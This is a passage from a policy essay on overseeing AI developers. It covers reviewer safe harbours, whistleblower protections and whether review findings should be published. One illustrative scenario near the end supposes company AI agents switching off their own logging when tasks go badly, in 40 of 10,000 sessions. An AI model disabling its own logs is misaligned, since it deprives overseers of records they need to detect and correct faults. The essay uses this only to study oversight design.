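Companies seem to report more of their own faults when they are rewarded for it and have reason to fear discovery. An embedded reviewer could give them that reason. But Pfaff and Sanchirico's result suggests that a company might exploit the reward by reporting many trivial faults to look open while hiding a serious one.

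For AI, immunity from fines is therefore a much better model than privilege. A state could waive the fine for a flaw that a company reported within, say, 30 days and repaired, provided the reviewer could see everything and the finding eventually became public. The protection should end once a reviewer has asked for the relevant records, since by then the company is only admitting what the reviewer is about to discover. Even so, the waiver might change few decisions. In the earlier model, the company loses 40 if a flaw is exposed, and looking for flaws is worthwhile only if that loss is below 15, so removing a fine of 1 makes almost no difference. A safe harbour would need to limit lawsuits too, which would take compensation away from people the flaw had harmed.

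Reviewers, too, need legal protection. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies promise not to sue over good-faith testing within the agreed scope. Brundage and colleagues would give such protection only to reviewers who follow good auditing practice. This is the easiest safe harbour to support because it keeps nothing from the public.

### Employees who report

An employee often knows about a fault first, whereas the remedies so far assume that a reviewer or the company knows about it. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees exposed more of them than auditors or the financial regulator did. In health care, where whistleblowers can receive a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the cases, compared with 14% in other industries. Of the employees who were named, 82% said they had lost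 their job, left under pressure or had their duties changed significantly.

California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act. They can sue over retaliation and recover their lawyers' fees, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. From January 2027, large developers in Illinois must have an anonymous internal reporting channel and provide monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly summaries to directors, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Employees there can also use a state hotline. Europe's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

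None of the American laws was written for conversations with embedded reviewers. An engineer in California who tells the attorney general about a dangerous flaw has clear protection, but one who tells METR about the same flaw may have none, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of the company. Lawmakers could fix this by adding approved reviewers to the list of people employees may tell. Such a change would have helped settle what OpenAI's staff could safely say to METR during the investigation of the break-in.

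The reviewers are in a similar position, since California protects a developer's employees and reviewers work for another organisation. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Grassley introduced in 2025, would also cover independent contractors, which might include some reviewers. Until a law clearly covers them, reviewers depend on their contracts. Charnock and colleagues want those contracts to preserve whistleblowing rights and to protect reviewers from retaliation by both their own organisation and the company.

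A company can get around such laws by giving another reason for a dismissal, such as careless handling of secrets. The employee may then spend years in court trying to prove the real motive. Honest companies also need to be able to dismiss people who leak, so no wording of the law will remove the problem entirely. A quick hearing before an independent person would help both sides more than a stronger right to sue.

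### Should a finding stay confidential?

These remedies can work with or without publication, and people who want strong oversight disagree about how much to publish. Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone can't justify trust in AI companies, because many important details are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret. They would send full reports to boards, executives and sometimes regulators, and give the public a summary or a redacted version. A company less worried about bad press would probably give reviewers more files, and its engineers would probably talk to them more freely.

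America's nuclear industry has done something like this since the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Its Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects every plant and keeps the ratings confidential, but the chief executives of the other operators see them, and a poor rating raises a plant's insurance premium. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom station in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the federal regulator closed the station after finding that operators had slept on duty. The institute then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment, and the company's top managers left. The institute's confidential criticism had far more effect once the regulator had shown that it would act.

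Bank examiners' findings are secret by law, and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 shows the danger. When it failed, the bank had 31 unresolved findings against it, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Regulators knew a great deal but acted too slowly, and depositors couldn't press the bank to fix faults they hadn't heard of.

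Freedman and Hadfield object to any system in which the public must trust companies to disclose their own failures. They would accept private inspectors if the law required and licensed them. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter goes further on openness by treating embedded review as a complement to public transparency and wider access for researchers. People who bear a model's risks without having agreed to them have a good claim to know what reviewers found, and they have little reason to trust an assurance they can't examine.

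Publicity can also change behaviour when a regulator already has the facts. Christensen, Floyd, Liu and Maffett (2017) studied an American rule that made companies include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. The records were already on a government website, but injuries at the affected mines still fell by 13% relative to other mines, presumably because investors and executives started to notice the records.

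### The same finding under each system

Suppose a reviewer discovers in March that a company's internal agents sometimes switch off their own logging when a task is going badly. It happened in 40 of 10,000 sessions, and two engineers had noticed it in January.

In a confidential review, the reviewer tells the company's head of safety that day and the oversight committee within a week. The engineers speak openly about January because nobody will publish what they say. If the committee is firm, the company suspends the agents until it has repaired the fault. The public reads in June that the review "raised one serious matter, which the company is addressing". Other developers, whose agents may have learned the same trick, find out nothing useful. If the committee lets the agents keep running because a release is near, nobody outside can question that decision.

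If the reviewer can publish, the company still gets time to make the repair, but in June the public learns about the 40 sessions and the two months of inaction. Other developers search their own logs, and customers and lawyers ask questions. But the company knew in advance that this could happen, so it may have kept those logs out of the review's scope. Its engineers may also have decided not to mention what happened in January, and the reviewer might then never have found the fault.

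Suppose, using invented numbers, that confidentiality gives the reviewer an 80% chance of finding a fault, and that the company then repairs it half the time. The chance of a repair is 40%. If publication lowers the chance of finding the fault to 45% but makes the company 90% likely to repair it once found, the chance of a repair is almost the same, at 41%. Adding a regulator who can order repairs to the confidential system might raise the chance that a fault is repaired once found from 50% to 85%, and the overall chance of a repair to 68%. So confidentiality is worth having mainly when someone with legal power receives the report.

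The two systems can also be used one after the other. The reviewer would immediately send the full finding to the oversight committee and a regulator, then publish the conclusion within 90 days, with enough evidence to support it. The company could ask for more time only if an attacker could still use the details. In this case the regulator would learn about the agents in March and the public in June, after the company had had time to repair them. Few companies would agree to these terms if their rivals could refuse, so a law would have to impose them on every large developer.
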